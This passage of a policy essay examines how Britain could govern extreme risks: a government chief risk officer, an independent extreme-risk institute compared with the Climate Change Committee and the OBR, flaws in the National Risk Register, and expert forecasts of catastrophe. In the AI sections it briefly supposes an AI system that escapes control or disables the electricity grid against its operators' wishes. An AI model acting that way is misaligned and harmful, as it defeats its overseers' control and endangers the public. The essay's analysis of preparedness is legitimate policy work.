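Even banks that take risk management seriously can leave their risk officers out of the biggest decisions. Ye (2026), in *Most banks embed risk appetite into business decisions*, reports that banks are more likely to exclude their risk staff when they launch products or enter new markets. These decisions commit a bank to new kinds of risk, and the bank has the least experience to draw on when making them.

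### What happened in government departments

The nearest British comparison is with departmental chief risk officers, who lead risk management in a single department or public body. Their number has more than doubled in the past decade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's (2026) report on the National Audit Office's *Risk management in government* (2026). In the auditors' survey of government risk professionals, 58% said their organisations typically brought them in too late to shape decisions. The auditors also found "limited evidence of major decisions or organizational direction changing" because of these professionals' advice.

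This kind of survey is limited because most specialists think people should consult them sooner, and a risk manager who arrives late may still improve a project. It also doesn't measure whether earlier advice would have been good. The auditors' own search for changed decisions is better evidence, though it will also have missed some influence, since a minister who quietly drops a bad idea after a conversation rarely leaves a record.

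Many departments write down their risk appetite, the amount of risk they are willing to accept in pursuit of their aims, but only 47% of those polled said that this affected decisions. In June 2026 most departments reported that most of their main risks exceeded the level they had said they would tolerate. The reasons included old computer systems, which a risk officer can point out but only someone with a budget can replace, and a shortage of specialist staff. Infosecurity Magazine notes both in the case of cybersecurity.

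British Library staff had identified the danger of giving more outside companies access to the library's computers, but attackers broke in before the library had made the changes it planned.

The National Audit Office concluded that most of the government's progress had been in tools, frameworks and processes, and that organisations varied widely in how far they used them to make decisions. Its good-practice guide fifteen years earlier (National Audit Office, 2011) had already called for engaged boards, clear ownership of risks and good information for decisions. Businesses also seem to have trouble using what their risk staff tell them. People Matters' *Only 30% of business leaders act on risk insights effectively* (2026) reports that only about three in ten business leaders told the consultancy Gartner that advice from audit, compliance and risk teams strongly influenced how they managed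 risk. Gartner sells advice on this problem, so its figure deserves some caution.

These results are discouraging for a government chief risk officer, but they do not transfer directly. The Government Actuary's Department separates "internal" risks to a department's own work, such as a failed project, from "external" risks to the country, such as a pandemic. In 2022, finance staff generally managed internal risks, while policy officials planned for external ones. Departmental chief risk officers deal mainly with internal risks, whereas the government's officer would deal mainly with external ones. The government's officer would have the advantage of not working for the permanent secretary whose plans were under review. But decisions about internal risks should be easier to influence, because projects fail and computers break often enough for managers to learn from them. If risk officers struggle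 to change decisions about old computers, they will probably find it even harder to change decisions about a disaster that may not happen for a century.

### Risk officers in the US government

The United States has risk officers in its federal agencies but none for the whole government. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, sets the rules in Circular A-123, which it revised in 2016 to cover the full range of risks an agency faces. Each agency must draw up a risk profile that lists the main risks to its objectives, what it is doing about each, how much risk remains and what it proposes to do next. The circular allows an agency to appoint a chief risk officer but does not require one.

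Some agencies already had a chief risk officer. The Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, created the post after a scandal in 2013 over its extra scrutiny of conservative groups that had applied for tax exemption. Its leaders had learned of the problem late and wanted a way for staff to raise such concerns sooner. This is a sensible use of a risk officer, but the risk concerned the agency's own conduct and reputation.

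The British system is broadly similar. HM Treasury's *The Orange Book* sets out principles for departments and arm's-length bodies, which then write their own detailed policies. For extreme risks, Britain could usefully copy the American rule that agencies discuss their risk profiles with the budget office as part of an annual review, because this involves people who influence agencies' funding. Neither system is well suited to a danger that threatens the whole country, because each agency starts from its own objectives. A dozen agencies might list a pandemic as a staffing problem without anyone having assessed whether the country could cope.

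### Paperwork and blame

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, has argued for more than twenty years that risk management can become a way of avoiding blame. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he wrote that when organisations hold professionals to account for everything that might go wrong, the professionals begin to manage the risk to their own reputations as well as, or instead of, the original risk. They keep records that will look good to an inquiry, add disclaimers to their advice and avoid judgements they might later have to defend. Procedures multiply because an auditor can check whether somebody followed a procedure much more easily than whether they exercised good judgement.

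In a 2005 essay on the rise of the chief risk officer, Power applied similar reasoning to the post itself. He argued that appointing a chief risk officer reassures regulators and the public that an organisation takes risk seriously, whether or not it changes what the organisation does, and also gives the organisation someone to blame. After the financial crisis, he argued in *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009) that the usual idea of risk appetite was too simple. Banks had treated it as a fixed amount they could write down and check themselves against, and had paid too little attention to how their own troubles could spread to other banks.

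Power would have predicted much of what the National Audit Office found. Departments have produced risk appetite statements, but half of their risk staff think these make no difference. The government has also produced a great deal of guidance. The office's *Overcoming challenges to managing risks in government* (2023) lists documents on risk appetite, risk reporting and staff skills from August 2021 alone, followed by guidance on managing portfolios of risks and a new edition of the Orange Book by May 2023.

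An alternative explanation is that, as the auditors noted, the people who lead risk teams are often too junior to get into the meetings where senior officials make decisions. If this is the main problem, the government should give risk officers more status, but if Power is right, that would mostly produce better-written documents. Someone could test this by comparing how often advice changed decisions in public bodies whose risk officer sits on the senior management team and in those whose officer is several grades lower. The results from banks favour the seniority explanation, since an officer's rank and pay formed part of the index that was associated with lower losses. But regulators and shareholders pressed those banks to act on warnings, and government departments face less pressure of this kind.

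Power's argument also bears on who should do the job. Ord wants someone whose main motive is to counter extreme risks rather than to advance their career. This is sensible, because an officer who hoped to become a permanent secretary would be tempted to write reports that offended nobody. A non-renewable term of about seven years might guard against this temptation better than relying on the candidate's motives.

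### Would departments do less?

Departments might also take less care over risk once the government had a chief risk officer. A health minister could leave the difficult parts of a pandemic plan to the officer's staff and then share out the blame if the plan failed, as bankers did after the 2008 financial crisis.

The Government Actuary's Department answers that accounting officers would keep ultimate responsibility for managing risks. An accounting officer, usually a permanent secretary, is accountable to Parliament for how a department spends its money. The Treasury is an encouraging precedent because it sets departments' budgets and must approve their largest projects, yet permanent secretaries still cannot excuse waste by saying that the Treasury agreed to it.

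The existing system also makes it easy for departments to avoid responsibility. Professional Security's *Government criticised for risk approach* reports that the Public Accounts Committee found that nobody in government had the job of assessing risks to the whole system and pressing departments to prepare for them. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained of "a resistance to constructive challenge". Without someone in that job, each department can assume that another has dealt with the parts of a disaster that fall outside its own responsibilities.

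Still, the worry is reasonable, and careful wording would help to address it. A bank's auditor gives an opinion on the accounts at a particular date and lists the problems it found, but the directors remain responsible for the accounts. In the same way, the officer could state which weaknesses remained in a department's plan and when the department had promised to fix them, but should not approve the plan. A minister would find it hard to use such a document to avoid blame.

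### Which extra powers would help?

Access to the prime minister would be the easiest addition. It would address the complaint that risk staff arrive late and cannot get into the right meetings. The officer would need the right to see major proposals before ministers settle them and to attend the cabinet committees that discuss emergencies and spending. But access depends on the prime minister's interest. A prime minister who had just lived through a pandemic would probably listen, but one who took office ten years later might never meet the officer.

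A veto would be less useful to a government's chief risk officer than to a bank's. Banks take risks by doing things, such as making loans, so a risk officer who can block them has real power. Governments are exposed to extreme risks mostly because they have failed to act, and a veto cannot make them build a flood wall or order vaccines. It would help in the smaller number of cases where the government is about to create a risk or remove a protection, for instance by opening a laboratory for dangerous pathogens, giving an AI system control of a critical service or running down an emergency stockpile.

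Even there, elected ministers should probably have the last word, and Whitehall already has a procedure that would let them keep it. When a permanent secretary thinks a minister's spending plan is improper, unworkable or poor value for money, they can ask for a written direction to proceed. A minister who gives one takes responsibility for the decision, and the department normally publishes the exchange. A similar rule for extreme risks would let a minister overrule the chief risk officer in writing, with a copy to Parliament. Ministers dislike giving written directions, so many would negotiate with the officer first.

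Giving the officer a budget would most directly answer the criticism that the job would only produce paperwork, because the officer could then pay for repairs instead of just asking for them. The fund in Ord's plan would mostly pay salaries, leaving little for urgent problems. But a much larger fund would create a problem critics already fear, which is that departments would stop spending their own money on preparation and wait for the officer to pay. As a compromise, the officer could pay half the cost of a project if the department paid the rest. Another option, which follows the American example, is for the officer to give a formal opinion in each spending review, when the Treasury divides money between departments for several years. This would cost nothing and would involve the officer before the important choices were made.

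Publication would make the officer's reports harder to suppress and give voters information about preparedness that they usually lack. But Power's argument suggests that if officials know everything they tell the officer will be published, they'll choose their words with an inquiry in mind, and the officer will learn less. Publishing some weaknesses would also help an attacker. The officer could instead publish a short judgement on each plan and give the sensitive detail to a parliamentary committee whose members can read classified material, as members of the Intelligence and Security Committee already do when overseeing the intelligence agencies.

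The most useful thing to publish might be how long known weaknesses stay unrepaired. Departments can improve their risk registers without making anyone safer, but the date a hospital tested its backup generators is harder to fake. The British Library would have scored well on identifying its risk but badly on repair time, and repair time would have been the more accurate guide to what happened next.

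## What would an extreme-risk institute do, and how could it stay independent?

Somebody also has to check the government chief risk officer's work, and Ord gives that job to a National Extreme Risks Institute. It would be a separate legal entity outside government with 13 staff. Six would be experts, one each for AI, biosecurity, climate, defence, the electricity grid and the government's management of extreme risks. The others would be a director, a research manager, a fundraiser, a head of communications and three people to run the office.

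The institute would research extreme risks, advise the chief risk officer and audit ministries. Its researchers would assess risks separately from the government, which Ord and colleagues think would reduce groupthink. They say Switzerland already has this arrangement. The institute's staff would also choose ministries that worried them and test those ministries' preparations. Britain has had little testing of this kind. Researchers at the Institute for Government found that, with so little outside scrutiny, officials generally assessed the country's preparedness only when a crisis arrived.

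Six experts would struggle to do all this. The biosecurity expert would have to keep up with the science of engineered pathogens, advise on the health ministry's plans and then inspect them. Ord budgets £49,700 for each expert's salary, a small fraction of what a leading AI company would pay the AI expert.

### Advising and auditing

An institute that audited defences it had recommended would be checking its own work, so different people should make the recommendations and do the audits. Ord's staffing table does not allow for this, because it gives the institute one expert per subject and describes all six as "providing recommendations" and none as an auditor.

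Ord returned to the design in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) that he wrote with the heads of two research centres. They call a clear distinction between the officer and the institute "fundamental", and say the institute would give ministers a second opinion. But under their proposal the institute would still both advise and audit, and its second opinion would be worth much less if it were on its own advice.

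Hiring a second expert in each field would solve most of the problem. At Ord's rates, it would add about £474,000 a year, taking the institute's cost to roughly £1.5 million. A cheaper method is to bring in outside reviewers for each audit and have the National Audit Office check whether the ministry did what it promised.

The institute could also limit its advice to what ministries should achieve. For example, it might say that hospitals should have power again within three days of a severe solar storm, and let the energy ministry decide how. Its staff could then test the result without having to defend a particular method, though outsiders would still need to check occasionally that three days was the right standard. This is probably the best option for a small institute, because it also keeps the experts from doing the ministries' work.

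### Answering to donors

Ord wants the institute to be able to raise its own money, so that a minister who disliked its reports could not silence it by cutting its grant. Private money would also help with salaries.

The main danger is that over a few years the institute's priorities would come to resemble its donors', which is harder to notice than a donor asking for a softer report. A technology billionaire might pay for three more AI experts, for example, while nobody offers to pay for work on the grid. Many of the richest people with an interest in extreme risks made their money in technology, and some own shares in the AI companies whose products the institute would assess. Private money can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund promised well over $100 million in 2022, much of it for work on extreme risks, and collapsed that November with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it.

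Ord and colleagues later preferred an endowment, a lump sum that the institute would invest and use to fund its work. If it spent 3.5% of the fund each year, it would need about £29 million to cover Ord's annual budget of £1.02 million. That is a small sum for a government, but Parliament would lose its easiest way to correct an institute that did poor work.

A reasonable compromise would be to pay for the audits with public money and allow private grants only for research. The institute could publish every grant, limit the share of its funding that comes from any one donor, and refuse money from companies it assesses. It might then not need a fundraiser, who would cost as much as another expert.

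### The Climate Change Committee

Britain already has two independent bodies that do similar work on other long-term problems. Parliament created the Climate Change Committee through the Climate Change Act 2008 to advise on cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate. It has a few dozen staff and costs several million pounds a year. It recommends carbon budgets, legal limits on the country's emissions over five-year periods, and reports to Parliament on progress every year.

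Ministers do not have to follow the Climate Change Committee's advice. If they set a carbon budget at a different level from the one it recommended, they must publish their reasons. They must also reply to its yearly report. After the 2025 report, the UK government published responses to all 43 recommendations addressed to it.

The committee has had the most success with targets. In February 2025 it advised the government to cut emissions to 87% below their 1990 level by 2040, as Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2025) reported. That cut is now a legal target, according to The Straits Times' *Heathrow Airport expansion at odds with Britain’s climate goals* (2026).

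It has had less success with decisions that require immediate sacrifices. In September 2026 it warned that expanding Heathrow Airport was incompatible with the country's climate goals unless aviation reached net-zero emissions by 2050, and said the conditions for that did not exist. The government still supports the expansion for the sake of economic growth. The committee's influence is being tested again now that carmakers want the government to lower the share of electric cars they must sell. The committee has told the transport secretary that doing so would probably mean missing legal climate targets, according to Primary Ignition's *CCC tells Transport Secretary that weakening the ZEV mandate would likely breach* (2026).

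This is roughly what we would expect from the account of politicians' incentives, since a target for 2040 mostly binds their successors. The targets still matter, because the committee can hold later ministers to them. But its 2026 progress report found that the government had no plans for 17% of the emissions cuts needed to meet the 2030 target, according to Carbon Brief.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility

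The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the economy and the public finances, and judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules. Its legal basis is an Act of 2011. It had 55 staff in March 2026, according to ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026). That is more than four times as many as Ord's institute would have. Like the Climate Change Committee, the OBR costs several million pounds a year.

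The OBR does not recommend policies, so it largely avoids the problem of auditing its own advice. Chancellors may reject its forecasts if they explain why to Parliament, but they normally use them. A 2015 charter, described in the encyclopedia article *Office for Budget Responsibility*, also requires the government to reply within a year to the OBR's report on long-term risks to the public finances.

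The OBR's forecasts can change policy within days. In March 2025 it judged that a package of welfare cuts would save less than ministers had claimed, and ministers added further cuts to sickness benefits just before the chancellor's Spring Statement. They dropped much of the package that summer after their own MPs rebelled. Ministers had changed benefits in a hurry to satisfy a forecast, so influence doesn't guarantee good policy. The OBR had already faced criticism for its supposed power when MPs began the inquiry that led to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

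The best-known case of a government ignoring the OBR came in September 2022, when Liz Truss's government announced very large tax cuts without publishing a forecast, although the OBR had offered one. Borrowing costs jumped and the government reversed most of the cuts within weeks. Parliament later gave the OBR the right to assess any very large tax or spending measure.

In July 2025 the OBR reported that the "triple lock", which raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%, was on course to cost about three times the original estimate by 2030, but ministers kept it. This case is more relevant to extreme risks than that of Truss, whom investors punished, because a chancellor faces no immediate penalty for a pension bill that grows over decades.

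### Choices that protect independence

An institute inside a ministry, like the government's AI Security Institute in the technology ministry, would hear about plans early and could use the ministry's staff and computers. But its own staff would depend for promotion on people whose work they had to criticise. Ord's separate institute would avoid this, but officials could more easily refuse to talk to it. Arm's-length bodies such as the Climate Change Committee and the OBR fall between these two models, with public money and legal duties but their own leaders. In a July 2026 debate published by Westminster Brief, Lord Harris, chair of the National Preparedness Commission, asked for a resilience body "a bit like the Climate Change Committee" that would check the government's work. The arm's-length model looks the most promising for an extreme-risk institute too.

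A minister could set up an institute in weeks, but the next minister could close it just as fast. A statute takes much longer and is hard to amend, so any mistakes in it tend to last, but opponents have to win a vote in Parliament to repeal it. For example, the Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act, but they must first win an election. An institute could have both speed and protection if it started work before the statute was passed, as the Office for Budget Responsibility did. George Osborne, then chancellor, set it up on a temporary basis in May 2010, and Parliament put it into statute the next year. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also called for a statutory body to check preparations for emergencies.

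An extreme-risk institute would need a legal right to government information as well as the security clearances that Ord and colleagues propose, because the weaknesses that matter most are often secret. Clearance only allows staff to read what a ministry decides to send them. The institute's right could resemble that of the OBR, which is entitled to any government information it reasonably needs and can require officials to explain it. In the July debate another peer complained that MPs had to rely on a redacted 14-page version of an intelligence report on the collapse of nature and its effect on food supplies. *The threat horizon*, from Wilton Park, a British conference centre for diplomats and officials, warns that overclassification prevents even ministers from engaging properly with security risks. But staff who used secret information could not always publish the evidence for their conclusions,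 so outsiders would have to take more on trust.

Ord does not say who would appoint or dismiss the institute's director. The chancellor chooses the three people who run the OBR, but the Treasury Committee must agree to each appointment and dismissal. Osborne wanted the committee to have this veto so that there would be "absolutely no doubt" about the OBR's independence. The committee's MPs say his argument might apply to other bodies whose chairs the government appoints. It would apply well to an extreme-risk institute. One drawback is that party politics may influence the choice or put good candidates off.

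A veto also doesn't force ministers to nominate anyone. When the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025, the Treasury took more than six months to propose a successor. The Climate Change Committee had an interim chair for about two years after Lord Deben left in 2023. An institute with only six experts would suffer more from a gap like this. The law could set a deadline, after which the parliamentary committee would choose from a shortlist.

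Neither body has a fully protected budget, since both depend on money from departments they criticise. Some years ago, Cuff reported in *Climate watchdog's work threatened by delays and funding cuts, experts warn* that a study had found limited budgets were hampering the Climate Change Committee's scrutiny. The committee's funding seems to have improved since then. In January 2026, a minister said its staff numbers had risen to meet increased demands (Parallel Parliament, *Climate Change Committee*, 2026). A budget set for at least five years by a direct vote in Parliament would protect an institute from a single angry minister, while still letting MPs cut its money if it did bad work.

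The right to publish is probably the most valuable protection. The OBR gave the Treasury the final copy of one recent report two working days before publishing it, which left officials time to prepare a response but not to negotiate the findings. But publishing alone may not achieve much. The Climate Change Committee's chief executive told a House of Commons committee that it is not enough to put reports online and hope MPs read them, especially when there are 1,000 pages of evidence.

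A small independent body may also struggle to keep secrets. Hughes resigned because outsiders had opened the OBR's November 2025 forecast before the chancellor presented her Budget. The OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) describes interim arrangements that use the government's website as well as the OBR's. A stolen list of weaknesses in the grid could help an attacker for years, much longer than the hour for which an early forecast can move markets. An extreme-risk institute should therefore keep classified material on the government's secure systems, even though this gives officials some control over its tools. The Climate Change Committee already shares IT services with the environment ministry.

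Finally, a duty to reply forces ministers to put their reasons on record, which helps MPs and journalists return to the subject later. The duty costs little, but officials can meet it with polite replies that commit nobody to anything. It would work better if each reply had to name a responsible official and a deadline, and if the institute then reported whether the work was done.

### Working without a yearly figure

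Each of these bodies can point to a number. The Climate Change Committee has annual emissions, and the OBR has "headroom", the margin by which it expects the government to meet its main borrowing rule. Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026) reported that in the October 2026 Budget the chancellor, John Healey, told MPs that headroom had fallen from £23.6 billion in March to £15 billion, and explained why he had chosen to use some of it. Journalists can report such a figure in a sentence, and ministers have to explain why it changed. Extreme risks have no equivalent figure, because the number of people killed by engineered pandemics may be zero every year until it is in the millions.

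The two bodies' records suggest that this matters a good deal. The Climate Change Committee also advises on adaptation, such as preparing homes and hospitals for heatwaves, where no single figure measures progress. The same Act covers this work, though a separate group of members leads it, and ministers have been slower to respond. In November 2026 MPs on the ESNZ Committee, which covers energy and climate policy, complained that the government had failed to act on the committee's recommendations and deliver adaptation at home. They asked for red, amber and green ratings of how well policies deal with climate risks. The OBR shows a similar pattern. Witnesses to the Treasury Committee praised the OBR's long-term reports, but chancellors build their Budgets around headroom.

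There are other explanations besides the missing figure. Emissions have binding legal targets, which adaptation lacks, and cutting emissions creates business for companies that build wind farms. Still, an extreme-risk institute would be more like the weaker half of each body's work than the stronger half.

The institute would also struggle to show that its judgements were sound. Ord suggests copying the OBR, which compares its forecasts with events every year. Even the OBR finds this difficult when the event is extreme. For the pandemic period, the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) judges a scenario from July 2020 instead of the official forecast from that March, which was made before anyone understood the scale of Covid. If the institute put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 200, decades could pass without anyone learning whether the true figure was 1 in 50 or 1 in 2,000.

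The institute could forecast smaller, more frequent events instead, such as laboratory accidents, regional blackouts or the results of the next safety tests on AI models. After a few years, readers would know whether its experts were generally too gloomy or too relaxed. This would give some evidence, though weak, of how well they judge catastrophes.

The institute's headline figure could measure preparation. Baroness Wheatcroft warned in the July debate that people tend to treat a risk as dealt with once it is on a register. The institute might pick the 20 most dangerous of the 89 risks on the National Risk Register and report each year how many of the plans for them had passed a realistic test by outsiders in the past three years. That would mean about seven tests a year, which six experts could just about manage with help from outside reviewers.

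Ministries would learn to prepare for the test, as schools do, so the institute would have to vary the scenarios and give little notice. The score would also miss any danger not on the list. Researchers should therefore be free to study unscored risks and to add to the list any that they find nobody has planned for.

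## How can a government assess and price a risk that has never happened?

Officials can estimate the chance of a river flood from decades of measurements, but nobody has such records for an engineered pandemic or for an AI system that escapes human control. The method behind Britain's National Risk Register works much better for floods than for the other two risks.

### How a danger gets a place on the grid

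Officials first ask departments, intelligence agencies and outside specialists which dangers to consider. *Building resilience*, a Royal Academy of Engineering paper that describes a review of the method, reports that in 2019 an event qualified if it could plausibly happen within two years and do significant harm. That year's list had more than 130 risks.

The lead government department for each risk then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". In the river-flood scenario, flooding in a large urban area lasts two weeks and cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. These scenarios give planners something concrete to prepare for, but the definition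 can exclude extreme risks before anyone scores them. An engineered disease that killed a third of the population would probably count as a highly unlikely extreme.

Next, officials estimate the chance of the scenario happening. For a flood they use past data, models and expert opinion, while for an attack they weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. They also score the scenario's impact on seven dimensions, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy. Panels of experts challenge the results, and each risk goes in one square of a five-by-five grid. The lowest likelihood band covers chances below 0.2% and the highest those above 25%.

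UK officials have changed the period over which they judge likelihood. In 2015 they considered attackers' capabilities over the next five years, and the *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* put attacks on a separate grid from natural hazards and accidents, warning that the two scales were not directly comparable. By 2019 officials were estimating the chance of each scenario in the next year. They now look five years ahead for hazards and accidents and two years ahead for attacks, because malicious threats change faster.

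This can distort comparisons. Suppose a flood and a cyberattack each have a 2% chance of happening in any year. The flood has a chance of nearly 10% over five years, while the cyberattack has a chance of about 4% over two, so the flood is rated one band higher. The 2015 edition avoided this by using two grids, but the 2026 edition puts all risks on one.

### What the engineers recommended

The Cabinet Office commissioned the academy's review in January 2021. The reviewers consulted more than 130 people and organisations that used or contributed to the assessment, and made 13 recommendations. They wanted departments to write several scenarios for each risk, because different versions of a disaster may need different responses. They also wanted more outside experts, a separate process for slow-moving risks, and reviews timed to how fast each risk changes. Above all, they thought the government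 should stop setting priorities mainly by likelihood, because nobody can estimate it with much confidence for events that have never happened.

The government adopted many of these ideas. According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023), the review's findings influenced changes to that year's assessment and register. The Cabinet Office removed "chronic" risks, which cause harm gradually, from the register and promised a separate process for them. The five-year view of hazards also fits the academy's complaint that short horizons leave too little time to build defences.

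The most radical recommendation was to try a grid that plots impact against preparedness. The published grid still plots impact against likelihood and shows most risks as a single scenario each.

### Where the grid misleads

The table compares three hypothetical events. The first has a 1-in-10 chance of happening and would cost £1 billion. The second has a 1-in-1,000 chance and would cost £1 trillion, about a third of what the British economy produces in a year. The third is a smaller rare disaster. The table uses the 2026 likelihood bands and the money bands from the 2020 register, and leaves out the other dimensions of impact.

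| Chance | Cost | Likelihood score | Impact score | Average loss (chance × cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | £1 billion | 4 | 4 | £100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | £1 trillion | 1 | 5 | £1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | £20 billion | 1 | 5 | £20 million |

The trillion-pound event has ten times the average loss of the billion-pound event, but a reader who starts at the top right corner of the grid will notice the billion-pound event first. The trillion-pound event is also in the same square as an event that would do a fiftieth of the damage.

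The main problem is that the top impact level has no upper limit. In the 2020 register, it began at £10 billion or 1,000 deaths. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports a similar threshold for 2023, with tens of billions of pounds of damage and more than 1,000 deaths. Covid killed over 200,000 people in Britain, and a disease that killed 20 million would get the same score. The lowest likelihood band is also too broad, covering both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in a million chance.

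Adding two more impact levels, each ten times worse than the last, would separate the rare events in the table. Even then, average loss would probably understate the danger of the trillion-pound event, because a country can borrow to cover a £1 billion loss much more easily than one a thousand times larger.

### What a vulnerability rating adds

Ord and the Royal Academy of Engineering both favour some form of vulnerability rating, which would add a measure of how well the country could cope. Officials can check much of this directly by counting generators, timing an evacuation or measuring how long a laboratory takes to identify an unfamiliar virus. The rating changes as the country prepares, whereas the chance of a solar storm stays the same whatever the government does. However, the academy warns that departments might cut funding for dangers they have prepared for well, including likely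 ones.

A vulnerability rating still depends on somebody deciding what the country should be able to withstand. That is fairly easy for a power cut but much harder for advanced AI, because researchers have not agreed which precautions would work.

### How the 2026 register treats AI

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July, lists 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios, up from 89 in the previous edition. Officials added seven and removed one, a threat to Russian gas supplies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. The new entries include interference in democracy, cyberattacks on water and data infrastructure, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen has the highest impact score and a 5–25% chance of occurring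 over five years.

AI appears mainly as something that makes other risks worse. In the guide's example, attackers can use AI to automate cyberattacks, which makes the attacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. The guide classes AI itself as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. In February 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. He replied that AI was already treated as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

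The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, covers 26 risks. It gives no probabilities, because the government thought conventional scoring worked poorly for long-lasting problems that affect whole systems. The analysis relied on published research, workshops about possible futures and maps of how one risk might worsen another. Its AI chapter discusses biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, job losses and an international arms race, and mentions that AI might help someone design a biological weapon. The chapter does not discuss an AI system that resists its developers' control, or estimate how many people any of these dangers could kill.

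The chronic label suits job losses, which may build up over years, but it fits a sudden disaster poorly. If an AI system disabled part of the electricity grid against its operators' wishes, ministers would face an emergency within minutes and would want a lead department that had already rehearsed for it. The classified National Security Risk Assessment may include such a case, since the government leaves some sensitive material out of the public register. In 2022, the US Congress ordered an assessment devoted to global catastrophes, but Britain has no public equivalent.

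In June 2026, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) set out possible futures for policymakers to test their plans against. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes five scenarios, including one in which rapid progress brings strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". *AI Scenarios 2030* states that it is not government policy, so it doesn't oblige any department to write a plan.

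### What the experts think

Ord's estimates, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), are the best known. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, nearly all of it from human activity. He puts asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers together at about 1 in 10,000. His figure for AI is 10%, based on a 50% chance that somebody builds human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that, if they do, it ends in existential catastrophe. He warns that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. In 2024, he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he did not give a new total.

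The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation, ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate, and 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records at predicting political and economic events over shorter periods. Participants explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median expert gave a 20% chance that, before 2100, a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 9%, and the two groups disagreed much more about the chance of human extinction.

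| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe in 100 years | Experts' median: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters' median: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | About 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | About 17% | 6% | 1% |

Ord's column is not strictly comparable with the superforecasters' estimates, because an existential catastrophe, unlike extinction, could leave survivors. Even so, his figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times theirs.

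Months of argument did little to close the gap between superforecasters and experts on AI. The superforecasters' record is a reason to trust them, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a year or two. The experts knew more about their subjects, though people who already worry about extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it.

In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters had estimated a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had estimated 8.6%. An AI system did so in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across all the questions checked, though, neither group was clearly more accurate, and the people most worried about extinction did about as well as the least worried.

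Other surveys give equally scattered results. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. They acknowledge that in an earlier survey, slight changes in wording changed such researchers' answers a great deal.

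A government cannot responsibly plan around any one of these numbers. But both groups in the tournament ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, so it deserves serious attention even from officials who trust the superforecasters. The order of the other dangers is less certain, since experts ranked engineered pandemics above nuclear war and superforecasters did the opposite. The government can go ahead now with measures that would be worthwhile even on the lowest estimates. If a measure makes sense only on Ord's figures, the government should probably first pay for research that might narrow the disagreement.

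Even officials who fully accepted Ord's estimates could give human extinction one of the lowest likelihood scores on the government's grid. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, his estimate for engineered pandemics comes to about 0.17% in five years, which falls in the lowest band, and his estimate for AI comes to about 0.5%, which falls in the second lowest.

### How the Treasury values the future and a life

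To decide how much to spend, officials also need a price. The Treasury's Green Book, its guide to weighing up spending proposals, makes a benefit count for less the later it arrives. HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives the formula behind the current rate:

*discount rate = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%*

Here δ is people's impatience and g is the expected growth in consumption per person. The term μ reflects how much less an extra pound is worth to a richer person. L is an allowance for disasters and other upheavals that would wipe out or transform a project's benefits.

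The discount rate falls to 3% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that. Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited such calculations to 125 years. Under these rules, £1 million of benefit a century from now is worth about £51,000 today. After complaints about the approach, the Treasury commissioned a further independent review and published it in *Green Book discount rate review 2026* (2026).

The Green Book has used a lower discount rate for lives and health, starting at 1.5%, because it assumes that people will value their safety more as they get richer. The lower rate matters a great deal for safeguards that may not save anyone for decades.

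British departments value preventing one death at roughly £2 million. The figure comes from what people will pay for small improvements in their own safety. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

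### An ordinary case for spending more

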